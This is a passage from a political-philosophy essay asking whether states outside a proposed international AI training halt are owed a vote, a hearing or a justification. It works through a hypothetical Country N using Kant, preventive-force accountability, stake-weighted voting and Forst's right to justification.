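Kant also probably wouldn't let the members force Country N to join. Later in the essay, he says states have "outgrown compulsion" by others to submit to a wider legal order, because they already have a lawful constitution at home. In his view, each state may and should demand that the others join a federation, but the federation would have no power to rule them. He hopes it will form around one powerful and enlightened republic and gradually spread as other states choose to join.

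Someone who fears extinction may find this exemption for states unconvincing, because a country's domestic laws give its neighbours no security if those laws permit the dangerous activity. Perhaps the principle about neighbours should therefore apply to states in full. Johnston's 2012 translation of *On Perpetual Peace* has the milder "require" where the older version has "compel", but in both the demand is for a law that the two sides share.

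Kant allows states to combine against a dangerous neighbour. He worried that governments that borrowed without limit to pay for wars would eventually go bankrupt and harm innocent states as well. He says those states may form an alliance against such a government and its measures. A coalition that refuses to sell chips to a state outside an AI agreement resembles this alliance more closely than one that bombs that state's data centres.

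### Judges in their own case

Kant's objection to relations between states is that each state judges its own case. The United States and China, which lead in AI, have done far more than Country N to create the danger. If imposing a risk on people gives them standing against those who impose it, Country N's people have long had standing against both governments.

The members can reply that they would be giving up the dangerous activity too. Past recklessness doesn't make the present danger less real, and a country that used to pollute a river can still object when its neighbour starts. This is a good reply, but the rules wouldn't be quite equal. Under the book draft, the executive council could authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as medical technology. A hospital network in a member state could therefore get an exception that Country N's clinics could not.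 Members would also keep the larger models they had already trained. Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting the restrictions might depend on a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI, and Country N would have no guaranteed say in when that project was safe.

The members would also judge their own use of force. Both drafts require the executive council to review every protective action. In the report draft, the council acts by consensus, so it could find an American strike unjustified only if the United States agreed. Members promise not to treat one another's protective actions as aggression, but Country N has made no such promise.

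The members might still claim to act for everyone, as the sixth premise requires, by arguing that nobody else can. A passer-by who is the only person able to stop a runaway lorry doesn't need anyone's vote first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

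This danger may justify emergency action, but it doesn't establish a continuing authority. If you smell gas from the flat next door, you may bang on the door, call the fire brigade and perhaps even break in, but that doesn't make you the landlord. MIRI expect their proposed halt to last for decades, which would give the members time to bring outsiders into the decision, or at least to let someone else judge the members' actions.

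### Preventive force with someone else as judge

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) argue that preventive force is justifiable only within institutions that hold states to account both before and after they use it. They define preventive force as military action begun in anticipation of harm that is neither under way nor imminent. They reject a total ban because waiting can lead to too many deaths, but they also want to protect weak countries from unjustified attack.

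A state that wanted to attack would first make a contract with a diverse group of states and present its evidence to the UN Security Council. It would agree in advance to let an impartial body judge the attack afterwards. If that body found the attack unjustified, the attacker would face sanctions. States that had opposed a justified attack would also face sanctions, which would discourage them from blocking action out of self-interest. If the Council refused permission, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own accountability rules.

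Buchanan and Keohane foresaw that a powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so they suggested that it deposit the money in advance. They also suggested that the Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the impartial body and its report as procedural. Vetoes don't apply to procedural votes, so the attacker couldn't use one to suppress the findings. Buchanan and Keohane wrote soon after the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction, which it still hadn't found nine months later.

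Applying the proposal to Country N would require considerable changes to the MIRI drafts. An appeal to the Security Council, which the drafts make optional, would become compulsory. The members would have to show what Country N's run could do, and Country N could answer them in public before anyone attacked. People from outside the agreement would review the action afterwards. The members could easily deposit the price of 650 chips in advance, but no deposit could make up for the deaths of data centre workers.

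Two features of the proposal don't transfer well to AI. The first is the coalition of democracies, because the report draft's American and Chinese council couldn't serve as one. Both governments can also veto Security Council decisions. In a later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane examine the Security Council's legitimacy in deciding on force across borders. That legitimacy matters even more if the states asking for permission also grant it.

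Reviewing the decision afterwards would also be difficult. If opponents blocked an attack and a superintelligence then killed everyone, nobody would be left to impose sanctions on them. If the attack went ahead, reviewers could find out how large the training run was, what the ministry wanted the model for, and what warnings it had received. But while inspectors could look for weapons in Iraq after the invasion, these reviewers could not find out what the model would have done, because nobody would have finished training it.

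Buchanan and Keohane wrote about military force, but a lighter version of their proposal could apply to chip sales. Members would publish their reasons for refusing an order, hear Country N's answer and let an outside reviewer decide whether the refusal was necessary. This would work better than a review of an air strike, because members could reverse a mistaken refusal much more easily, by delivering the chips.

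## Influence in proportion to stakes

An outside reviewer could overturn a bad refusal to sell chips, but Country N would still have had no part in writing the rules. Giving it one vote among many might not help much, because countries that care far less about the result could outvote it. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (Stilz 2024) gives the example of factories in Peru that pollute the air of Bolivia. If both peoples voted on emission limits, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians.

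In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They define a person's stake as how much better or worse that person's life would go under one option than another. They measure this by human flourishing rather than money, and feeling strongly about an issue doesn't increase a person's stake. Under this principle, the Bolivians would win if the pollution harmed each of them more than three times as much as it benefited each Peruvian.

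The principle also makes membership in the demos a matter of degree, whereas most accounts either include a person fully or leave her out. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give no power to people with nothing at stake, and give everyone else power in proportion to what they could gain or lose.

When Stockholm held a referendum on a congestion tax in 2006, it had to either include people or exclude them. About 53 percent voted yes. Commuters from the surrounding municipalities would also have to pay the tax, so 14 of those municipalities held their own referendums. Berndt Rasmussen (2013) notes in *Democracy and the Common Good* that all the votes combined would have produced a 52.5 percent majority against the tax. If votes were weighted by stakes, a daily commuter might count as much as a resident, and someone who drives into the city twice a year would hardly count at all.

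Weighting votes by stakes makes a very large electorate less of a threat to the people with the most to lose. If a decision affects 1,000 people deeply and a million others one ten-thousandth as much, the million together get only a tenth as many votes as the thousand. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that every election so far has used unequal weights, usually one for each citizen and zero for everybody else. The boundary problem remains, though, because somebody has to decide how many votes each party gets, and a vote on that would need its own weights.

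### The weighted-vote result

Besides fairness, Brighouse and Fleurbaey have a mathematical argument for their principle. Suppose some parties vote on a proposal, and let sᵢ be what party i gains if it passes. A loss makes sᵢ negative. Each party votes for whichever side is better for it and casts |sᵢ| votes, the size of its stake without the sign. The votes in favour then add up to the total gains and the votes against to the total losses, so

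votes for − votes against = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ.

The proposal therefore passes exactly when the sum is positive, which means that it does more good than harm overall.

The case for weighting votes by stakes assumes a common scale for comparing one party's gains with another's losses. It also assumes that the parties report their stakes honestly and vote in their own interest. Berndt Rasmussen shows that the last assumption can be weakened. The rule still works if some voters aim at the common good. If voters sometimes misjudge what is good for them, the rule almost certainly gives the best result when there are enough voters.

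Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still need to vote when the stakes are already known, because the weights reflect only the size of a stake, not its direction. An outsider may know that a new dam matters enormously to the people in a valley without knowing whether they want it.

Suppose that a cap on training compute would benefit each of four members by 2 units and harm Country N by 9. The cap passes by 4 votes to 1 if each state has one vote, but fails by 8 to 9 if votes are weighted in proportion to each state's stake.

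The members could still pass the cap by reducing Country N's loss. If they gave its clinics time in monitored data centres worth 3 units, and each lost a quarter of a unit by doing so, the cap would pass by 7 to 6. Under equal votes they would have no reason to make the offer, since they would win anyway.

Country N has 53 percent of the stakes in the original vote but all of the power, because its 9 votes beat the other 8 however the members vote. A voter can also have a stake but no power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention a voter with one vote who can never change the result against three others with two votes each. They don't insist that power be exactly proportional to stakes, and they think it is better to fix the weights. This seems right for a single decision, where N's victory avoids a net loss, but the members might find it hard to accept that one country can decide alone.

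### Adding a small chance of catastrophe

The example so far leaves out the reason for having a cap. Suppose each of the five states would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe, and the cap makes that catastrophe one percentage point less likely. That is worth 10 units to each state. Each member now gains 12 and Country N gains 1, so every state should vote for the cap.

But N's government may think the cap lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point, which is worth 1 unit to each state. It then expects to lose 8 units and each member to gain 3. The two sides agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and on what N's language model is worth, but they disagree about how much the cap lowers the risk.

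Even on N's own estimate, the cap passes by 12 to 8. The cap does more good than harm overall if it lowers the risk by more than 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000, but N benefits only if the reduction is more than 0.9 points. If the reduction falls between those figures, the weighted vote imposes a loss on N to benefit the others. The principle therefore gives Country N little protection from a cap that makes everyone slightly safer, although it protected N from a cap with modest benefits.

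If N thought the reduction was only 0.01 points, the result would depend on whose estimate set the weights. If N's estimate set them all, the cap would fail by 8.4 votes to 8.9. If each state's own estimate set its weight, the members would have 48 votes and the cap would pass easily. This second method rewards alarm by giving a government more votes when it believes the danger is greater.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with people voting on conflicting beliefs if each belief is reasonable. One could therefore use a common estimate to set the weights and let each state vote on its own beliefs. But if the common estimate were one percentage point, N would have a single vote, because its expected gain of 10 exceeds its expected loss of 9 by only 1. At 0.9 points it would have no vote, although it could lose a great deal from the decision. Counting the 9 and the 10 separately would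 avoid this, but the weighted vote would no longer be guaranteed to pick the better option.

The members might ask for extra votes because their scientists understand the danger better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this, as they reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people several votes. Knowing more about AI doesn't entitle anyone to represent other people's interests. Experts should get their influence by persuading voters.

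### Stakes when everyone could die

Saying that a catastrophe would cost every state 1,000 units was a simplification. If everyone might die, each person has roughly the same thing to lose, so a country's stake depends mainly on its population. India and China would each have about 17 percent of the votes on extinction risk, the United States about 4 percent, and Country N half a percent. The report draft's two-member council would be hard to defend on this basis, since India has four times as many people at risk as the United States.

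An important objection to global democracy is weaker when the vote concerns only the risk of extinction. *Global Democracy* (Oxford University Press, 2019) argues that equal votes treat people as equals only if they have roughly equal stakes in the whole set of issues under decision. People usually have such stakes within a modern state, but not across the world. World trade, for example, accounts for 10 to 15 percent of some economies and 60 to 70 percent of others. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, notes that a similar view held by the philosopher Thomas Christiano implies that law made by equal votes is illegitimate when stakes are unequal. Extinction is unusual because the stakes may be nearly equal everywhere, so a worldwide vote on that risk alone could meet the equal-stakes condition.

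The cap would pass less easily if it also took something valuable from some countries. Suppose it lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million. It would then save an expected 40 lives in Country N, which has 40 million people, and a good language model in the country's clinics might save more than that. If the cap lowered the chance by one in a thousand, it would save an expected 40,000 lives there, and losing the model would matter much less by comparison.

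How much influence a state should have therefore differs from one decision to another. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes separately for each pair of options, because someone may care a lot about the choice between A and B but hardly at all about the choice between B and C. A worldwide cap could change everyone's chance of survival, so Country N's stake in it is a small share of the total. One order for 650 chips probably changes that chance very little, but it decides whether N gets its model. N should therefore have much more power over its own chip order than over the cap. The members could reply that granting every such order would destroy the cap, but they would then have to show how many exceptions it could survive.

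Lost development probably counts for more in poor countries, since a tool that helps one overworked nurse see more patients does more good where there are few nurses. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also allow for giving priority to people who are badly off. Their version of the theorem first applies a function that shrinks differences at higher levels of well-being. With square roots, for instance, a fall from 9 to 4 counts as 1, while a fall from 100 to 95 counts as only about 0.25, so the worse-off person gets about four times as many votes for the same five-unit loss.

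When lives are at stake, this weighting favours the richer person. If death means falling to zero, the person at 9 loses 3 and the person at 100 loses 10. A poor country would get extra votes on clinics but fewer votes than a rich country on whether its own people survive. I suspect few supporters of the principle would accept that.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by a theory of justice, and such a theory could count every life equally. But the number of votes each country gets would then depend on a moral theory that some of the voters reject.

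### Who measures the stakes?

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) agree with Brighouse and Fleurbaey that votes should be weighted by how much a decision affects each person, but they base this on personal autonomy. One of their objections to Brighouse and Fleurbaey is that the weights depend on a particular view of justice. People who disagree about justice should settle the matter together, they argue, and building one answer into the weights prevents them from doing so. This is a serious problem for an AI agreement, because its members would have to fix the weights before Country N had any voting weight of its own.

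Their other main criticism is less convincing. They read Brighouse and Fleurbaey as measuring a person's stake by how far she falls short of what justice entitles her to. On that reading, a badly off person whom a decision barely affects could outvote someone whose life plans depend on it. But in the theorem, the weight is the *difference* the decision makes to a person, so someone it barely affects gets few votes even if she is badly off.

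Angell and Huseby also consider whether weighted votes would let the rich dominate. An AI company might lose billions under a cap, far more than Country N would spend on its model. They reply that a large sum of money doesn't always mean a strong interest. Autonomy may also matter more to people who have little of it. The reply is fair, but someone still has to judge how a company's lost billions compare with a nurse's loss of a tool.

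If the parties report their own stakes, they will exaggerate. In the first example, Country N wins by a single vote, so each side could change the result by adding a few units to its claim. Quadratic voting, which *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl 2015) discusses for democratic politics, makes exaggeration expensive because voters pay the square of the number of votes they buy. A voter who already has v votes pays about 2v for the next one, so she stops buying when that equals what another vote is worth to her. A voter with three times the stake therefore buys three times as many votes. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl 2014) shows that under standard conditions this produces efficient decisions in large populations.

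Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, suggest that quadratic voting could in theory improve decisions between states, though they think it may be too unusual to adopt soon. An AI council, however, would have few voters, and their budgets would be so unequal that the United States could easily outbid Country N.

Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total amount of voting power to divide among decisions. Country N could use most of its votes on chips, but it would have fewer left for other decisions. Angell and Huseby object that, because Goodin and Tanasoca also take into account how powerful a voter's country is, a Frenchman with a partner in Australia could have a weaker vote there than a Swede in the same position. This does seem unfair as an ideal, but people in Country N might be glad if powerful countries' votes counted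 for less in an AI council.

Another objection is that unequal votes mark some people as inferior. Bengtson (2020), in *Who Should Decide?*, replies that people can relate as equals without having equal votes, and that equality may sometimes require unequal ones. He compares a doctor with an uneducated person. The doctor can leave the country more easily, so a given decision is less of a threat to her control over her life. The uneducated person could complain that equal votes treat the doctor's autonomy as more important than his. China is in a position like the doctor's because it makes some AI chips of its own, while Country N has no alternative if both great powers refuse it.

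Bengtson's reply works best if the weights change with each decision, so that nobody always has the least weight. A permanent list of countries with many votes and countries with few would look like a ranking, even if the weights were calculated honestly.

Stilz makes a more basic objection, that some people with a stake should get no say at all. In the case of the four suitors, she thinks giving each a small vote is no better than giving each an equal one. Similarly, when the Navajo Nation chooses the language of instruction in its schools, textbook sellers elsewhere may gain or lose, but the decision belongs to the Navajo alone. Country N could say the same about teaching children in its own language. The comparison holds for foreign companies that want to sell it their own models, but not for people abroad whose lives the training run might endanger, since Stilz accepts that justice limits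 what a self-governing group may do to outsiders.

Nobody is likely to calculate these weights exactly. But proportionality could still serve as an ideal for choosing between simpler voting rules, which is how Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, treats the all-affected principle. It can also apply to entitlements other than votes. Warren points out that democracies already give some entitlements by need, such as cancer treatment for cancer patients. Country N could likewise have a right to a hearing whenever a decision burdens it much more than it burdens others.

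### How other voting rules compare

The table applies four rules to the first example, in which the cap helps each of four members by 2 and harms Country N by 9. It assumes that each member has 100 million people and that two of them, the leading powers, sit on a council that decides by agreement. The last column gives N's share of the votes if the only thing at stake is everyone's survival.

| Rule | Result in the first example | Country N's share of the votes | Its share if only survival is at stake |
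|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | Passes, 4 to 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Votes by population | Passes, 400 to 40 | 9% | 9% |
| Council of two leading powers | Passes, 2 to 0 | None | None |
| Votes by stakes | Fails, 8 to 9 | 53% | 9% |

If every state has one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, Country N has too little influence over its own chips and too much over human survival. Each person in a small country also has far more influence than each person in a large one.

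Weighting states' votes by population roughly matches their stakes in avoiding extinction. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) finds that population is not always the right basis, even if the aim is to give every individual equal influence. If people's preferences are independent, a delegate's votes should be proportional to the square root of the population represented. Population itself quickly becomes the better basis as opinion divides along national lines, as it probably would in a dispute over who may have chips.

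Either method gives the votes to governments, whose citizens may disagree with them. *The Perversity of Weighted Voting* argues that weighting representatives' votes by population can violate the principle that taking part shouldn't hurt a voter. Something similar might happen here, because a woman in a populous country who wants a strict cap adds to her government's weight even if it votes against one.

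The council of leading powers does worst by the proportionality standard. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count threats and bribes as part of a party's power, and would ideally offset such influence with a smaller formal share. The United States and China can already put pressure on other countries through the chip supply, so if anything they should have fewer votes than their stakes suggest.

The case for the council is that no agreement can work without these two governments. Forethought's rough survey, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), finds that weighted voting makes powerful states more willing to join but leaves weaker ones more exposed to exploitation. At the International Monetary Fund, the weights depend mainly on the size of a country's economy, its openness, its reserves and how variable its trade and capital flows are. Amendments need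 85 percent of the votes, which gives the United States alone an effective veto. Developing countries have long complained that such systems underrepresent them, so Country N might be suspicious of an offer of weighted votes.

Some bodies protect minorities with a large stake without measuring stakes exactly. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, divides states into groups with different interests. Major decisions need two-thirds of the whole council and a majority in each group. An AI agreement could similarly have a group for countries that make no advanced chips. That group could have a veto over rules that deny its members chips for training runs below the agreement's cap, but not over the cap itself, because a veto there would make everyone's survival depend on a minority.

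## Whether a government's refusal to join gives up its people's claim

A voting group for countries that make no advanced chips would help only countries that joined the agreement. If Country N stays out and complains that it has no say, the members can answer that it could have joined and chose not to. A citizen who stays home on election day can't complain that nobody let her vote, because a democracy owes her only the opportunity.

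For this reply to work, four things have to be true:

1. The members made Country N a real offer.
2. The terms were fair, and N was free to refuse them.
3. N's government spoke for its people when it refused.
4. The refusal still binds people who were children at the time, or not yet born.

The third premise is necessary because states make agreements, while the democratic principles give claims to persons.

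### An elected parliament says no

The reply is most convincing if N's parliament rejects membership by 120 votes to 80, after an election fought over the question and without threats from abroad. Parliament would have weighed the conference vote and the chips that the book draft offers against the inspectors and the limits on research, and declined. N's ambassador could hardly demand a vote in the conference soon afterwards.

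N's refusal to join doesn't mean that it accepted whatever the members do to it afterwards. If you decline to join a residents' association, you can't vote on its budget. But if the association then blocks your driveway, it can't defend itself by saying that you should have joined, because your refusal has no bearing on whether it had a right to block the driveway. Likewise, whether the members may restrict N's training run depends on whether the run is dangerous enough to justify the restriction, not on whether they made an offer or N refused it. The offer still matters somewhat, because it gave N a chance to be heard.

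The comparison with the non-voter is also flawed. She keeps her vote for the next election and never had to promise anything to get it, whereas Country N could get a vote only by also taking on all of a member's duties.

Suppose the nurse voted for a party that wanted to join. She lost a fair vote, so any complaint she has about N's absence from the conference is against her fellow citizens. But parliament decided only whether to join, not whether the members may bomb a data centre near her clinic ten years later, so its vote does not seem to have given up her claim to a hearing about that.

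### When the members turn a country away

If N's government asks to join and the members refuse, perhaps because they doubt that it can stop smugglers, the reply's first premise is false. The members may have good reasons to refuse, but N's people have lost none of their claim. Taiwan would probably be refused even if its government wanted to join.

An offer to join can also come with a condition. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin 2026) reports, citing a draft letter seen by Reuters, that in August 2026 the US government was preparing to tell dozens of countries that it would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also signed up to China's AI framework. The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which condemned the plan, and the coalition isn't an agreement to limit AI. But the condition matters for the open-offer reply. Pakistan's foreign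 minister backed a China-led initiative for AI cooperation in September, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). If Pakistan stayed out of the American coalition for the sake of that initiative, its refusal wouldn't show that it objected to the coalition's own rules.

### Refusing at a price

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, including reluctant ones. They would first offer benefits, such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and consider economic sanctions if stronger incentives were needed. Suppose a state refuses, loses a third of its exports to sanctions and signs a year later. We can infer only that its government preferred membership to sanctions.

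Pressure also makes the terms worse. In the earlier voting example, N lost 9 units under the cap, and time in monitored data centres would have reduced that to 6 with little loss to the members. If N loses only 5 units by refusing, it will turn down both versions, and the members will have to offer something better. If sanctions raise the loss from refusing to 10, N will sign the version that loses it 9, and the members have no reason to offer the milder one.

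If the members defend sanctions as a fair response to a country that endangers everyone, they may be right, but their argument then rests entirely on the danger and not on N's choice. A state that joins under pressure does gain something if it gets a vote it can use to press for changes, but only the book draft guarantees one.

### Who refused, and for how long

Suppose a dictator rules Country N and refuses to join because he doesn't want inspectors in his data centres, although most of his people want the agreement's protection. He can't give up their claim, because they never authorised him to speak for them. But if he had joined, his ambassador would have voted as he wished, and the people would still have had no say. So if the members disregard an unelected government's refusal, they should also question whether an unelected government's vote represents its people. This question applies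 to China, whose government faces no competitive national elections and would hold one of the two founding seats in the report draft.

The members still have practical reasons to accept the dictator's answer. They have nobody else to deal with, and a rule that let them decide which governments represent their people would be easy to abuse.

Even an elected parliament represents only the voters of its own time, and the halt could last for decades. Thirty years after the parliamentary vote, every citizen under 48 will have been a child or unborn when it took place, and in a country with a young population, that will be most adults. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017) quotes Rousseau's view that a people can always change its laws, even the best of them. If N's parliament can reverse its decision and the members would still admit N on the original terms, the old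 refusal binds nobody, and each new parliament that stays out makes the choice again. The fourth premise is a problem only if the offer expires or its terms get worse.

However, no later parliament can take part in writing the agreement. The same is true of every constitution, and people born later in member states would be in the same position. Later generations usually get a power to amend instead, which the report draft reserves for the council.

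### Signing a finished text

The founders will have decided what a vote inside the agreement can change before Country N gets one. The political theorist Williams, in *Deterritorializing Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that the all-affected and all-subjected principles are good for judging existing powers but offer little help with creating new ones. Often nobody can make a binding decision at all, as with much of climate policy. The same is true of limits on AI training, which no international body can set.

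Williams fills this gap with the idea of constituent power, the authority of people to associate freely and jointly establish the order that will govern them. She takes it partly from Emmanuel Sieyès, a thinker of the French Revolution. He distinguished it from the constituted powers, such as a legislature, which act under a constitution and can't rewrite it. He described three stages in founding a political order. First, separate individuals want to unite. They then deliberate until they have a common will. Finally, because there are too many of them to keep meeting, they entrust some members with limited powers, which they can take back.

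Under the report draft, the United States and China could complete the first two stages by themselves, agreeing on the cap, the research restrictions and the council's membership before asking other states to sign. Country N would arrive only at the third stage, with representatives it had never appointed. Even a vote in the book draft's conference would give N only a share in a constituted power, under a text that already reserved chips for members. N could block amendments to that text, but this would do little to help it change the text.

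An invitation to negotiate would reach N while the terms were still open. Scher and colleagues say that the training limits could change during negotiations. N could propose an exception for public-service models trained under inspection, and other countries with similar plans could support it. The two great powers might still reject the exception, and N might end up with the same text it would have received without negotiating. But they would have to respond to the proposal, possibly to ten governments at once. If N then refused to sign, its refusal would be better evidence of what it objected to.

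Williams thinks the founders of a new order must take account of people whose interests it significantly affects, and respect the equal freedom of people who become subject to it, even if those people are outsiders. She doesn't require everyone to take part in the founding, so a small group could start an AI agreement as long as it didn't ignore Country N. It is doubtful that two governments signing a treaty would exercise constituent power at all, because Williams has in mind people organising across borders. Her examples include the climate movement and La Vía Campesina, an international peasants' organisation.

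The political theorist Hans Agné takes the stricter view that it is illegitimate to define a people through a process that begins by excluding some. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* rejects this on the ground that exclusion isn't always wrong. Universities, for instance, turn down job candidates whose research doesn't suit them. This is fair about exclusion in general, but the rejected candidates don't have to live with the university's rules.

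The drafters want a small council so that it can act quickly. Speed is also a reason to have few founders, since talks among nearly 200 states could finish too late to avert the danger. But Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would leave time to bring other states into the negotiations. If an emergency forced the two powers to act sooner, they could adopt provisional terms that would lapse unless a wider conference approved them.

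### What other governments have asked for

The United States and China have begun to settle some AI questions with each other. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on an "incident line" for AI emergencies. García Herrero (2026) complained in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that the rest of the world was not part of the conversation. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must stay in charge of major military AI decisions, though neither side has explained how this will work. Neither deal caps training runs. The American government is also wary of wider talks. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to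 the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Many other governments want a part in writing the rules. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects some of them. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her demand is close to the all-affected principle, applied to states instead of people, and an offer to sign a finished text wouldn't meet it. South Africa's foreign minister wanted Africa to have a stake in shaping the rules and linked this to the continent's critical minerals. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention.

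The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries simply receiving norms they had not adequately helped to create, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports that a minister from the Bahamas asked for small island states to be included in global AI initiatives from the start.

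Some governments mainly want others to leave them alone. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models according to its own priorities. A year earlier, another Indian official had said that AI standards should take account of interdependence across borders, which is harder to reconcile with that right (George (2025), *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to giving governments any control over AI innovation. A vote on the level of a cap would do little for these three governments, since a majority could still impose a cap on them.

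Pakistan's position is closer to Country N's complaint about chips. In September 2025 its defence minister warned against AI becoming a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. A year later its foreign minister took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A state could accept a cap on those terms and still object when members withhold chips for runs below the cap.

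Not all governments outside the leading AI powers resist limits. Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release and for exploring an international institution, and 22 leaders supported it at the start. In November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also said that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. These two aims would conflict under a strict cap. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports a proposal for shared regional pools of AI chips. If inspectors monitored such a pool, N's clinics could use it without weakening a cap.

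### Through governments or around them

These are all governments' positions, and some of their citizens surely disagree. If people can claim a say only through their governments, the nurse who lost the vote at home cannot bring a claim to the agreement's members, and neither can the dictator's subjects.

Going directly to the population also has drawbacks. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) urged a UN dialogue to support an approach to AI led by developing countries. Civil society groups like these can raise matters that governments would rather avoid. But Williams warns that advocacy isn't democratic unless the advocates answer to the people they claim to represent, even if it leads to more equal results. The nurse can't vote out a campaign group as she can her parliament. Members could also choose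 to hear only the groups that agree with them. And only a government can promise to admit inspectors or close a data centre.

It would make sense to use both routes for different purposes. N's government would negotiate the terms, because whoever agrees to them must be able to carry them out. Individuals could complain about particular measures, because the head of the laboratory knows how a refused chip order has affected her, and people who live beside a data centre know who works there at night. This would give a dictator's subjects at least one route that didn't depend on him, provided they could use it safely.

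The two routes may still lead to opposite answers. Suppose N's elected parliament has refused to join, and the nurse, who fears superintelligence more than she wants the language model, writes to the council asking it to enforce the cap against her own country. The council should hear her evidence about the danger, but it should not treat her request as N's consent, because that would let one person override an elected parliament.

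## The right to justification as an alternative to a vote

The nurse who writes to the council wants an answer, which a vote would not guarantee her. People outside an agreement may have a similar claim to good reasons for what its members do to them, whether or not they have a claim to vote. Valentini (2024) provides a starting point for this idea in *Who Should Decide? Beyond the Democratic Boundary Problem*. She defines coercion broadly enough to include dismissing employees, but denies that coercing people always obliges you to let them take part in the decision. For example, you may keep an intruder out of your flat without consulting him.

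Valentini thinks democracy is worth having when it serves deeper values, including equality, peace, security and basic rights. By democracy, she means a set of institutions, such as free elections, universal suffrage and something like majority rule. These institutions may fail to serve those values in a bitterly divided country where nobody trusts anyone else. She would therefore choose whichever arrangement best serves the values at stake in a given case, which will not always be a democratic one. She thinks theorists who argue about the boundary problem start in the wrong place, because they usually treat democracy as valuable in itself and ask whom a decision must include to count as democratic.

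On this view, neither principle of inclusion holds as a general rule. A university department may let all its members vote on a new lecturer, leave the choice to a small committee or bring in outside experts. Each can be right for some departments, but the all-affected principle clearly supports only the vote. Valentini thinks being affected matters more to *how* people should decide than to *who* should decide, because decision-makers should usually take account of the interests they affect. The all-subjected principle has exceptions too, since a teacher has authority over her pupils but need not give them a say in the exam questions.

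Having a vote on a decision may also not be enough to oblige you to obey it. Suppose your neighbours hold a referendum on an expensive scheme to beautify the street. You could vote but don't bother, and the scheme passes. Valentini thinks you still have no duty to pay. If she is right, having a vote in the conference of an AI agreement wouldn't by itself oblige Country N to obey the conference.

She tests her approach on two votes in 2016 from which she was excluded as an Italian living in Britain. The American presidential election probably affected her more than the Brexit referendum did, but her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more. Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas a world electorate for American presidents is impossible at present. Britain was also changing the terms on which those residents had come, although she admits this is debatable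 because every member state had the right to leave. Fung and Gray stress her contribution to British society, but she gives that little weight in the chapter. A laboratory in Country N would have a complaint similar to the residents' if it bought 650 chips under today's rules, planned around them and then lost the use of them under a new agreement. It would not have that complaint about chips it had never been able to buy.

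### Reasons nobody could reasonably reject

If a vote is not always the right answer, outsiders might claim something else. The political theorist Rainer Forst proposes one such claim in detail, though he doesn't intend it as a substitute for democracy. In *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification*, Forst (2014) complains that theorists of justice tend to picture a mother dividing a cake. They ask how large each slice should be, but not who baked the cake or who gets to play the mother. He would ask the last two questions first, because he thinks justice is mainly about how people treat one another and who has power over whom.

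Forst argues that everyone has a right to justification, meaning that nobody may subject them to a rule or a relationship of power without reasons they could not reasonably reject. He bases this right on respect. People give reasons for what they do and expect them from others, so respecting a person means treating her as an equal authority on how others may treat her. The idea comes from Kant, who thought that a man who makes a false promise wrongs his victim by using her in a way she could not agree to. Forst (2017) adds in *The Justification of Basic Rights* that people keep the right even if they are unable to reason or have committed terrible crimes.

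A justification has to pass two tests, reciprocity and generality. Reciprocity forbids you to claim something you deny to others, or to impose your own views, interests or values on people who have no reason to share them. Generality requires you to include everyone the rule is supposed to apply to or, when you are justifying an action towards others rather than a rule, everyone the action affects in a morally relevant way.

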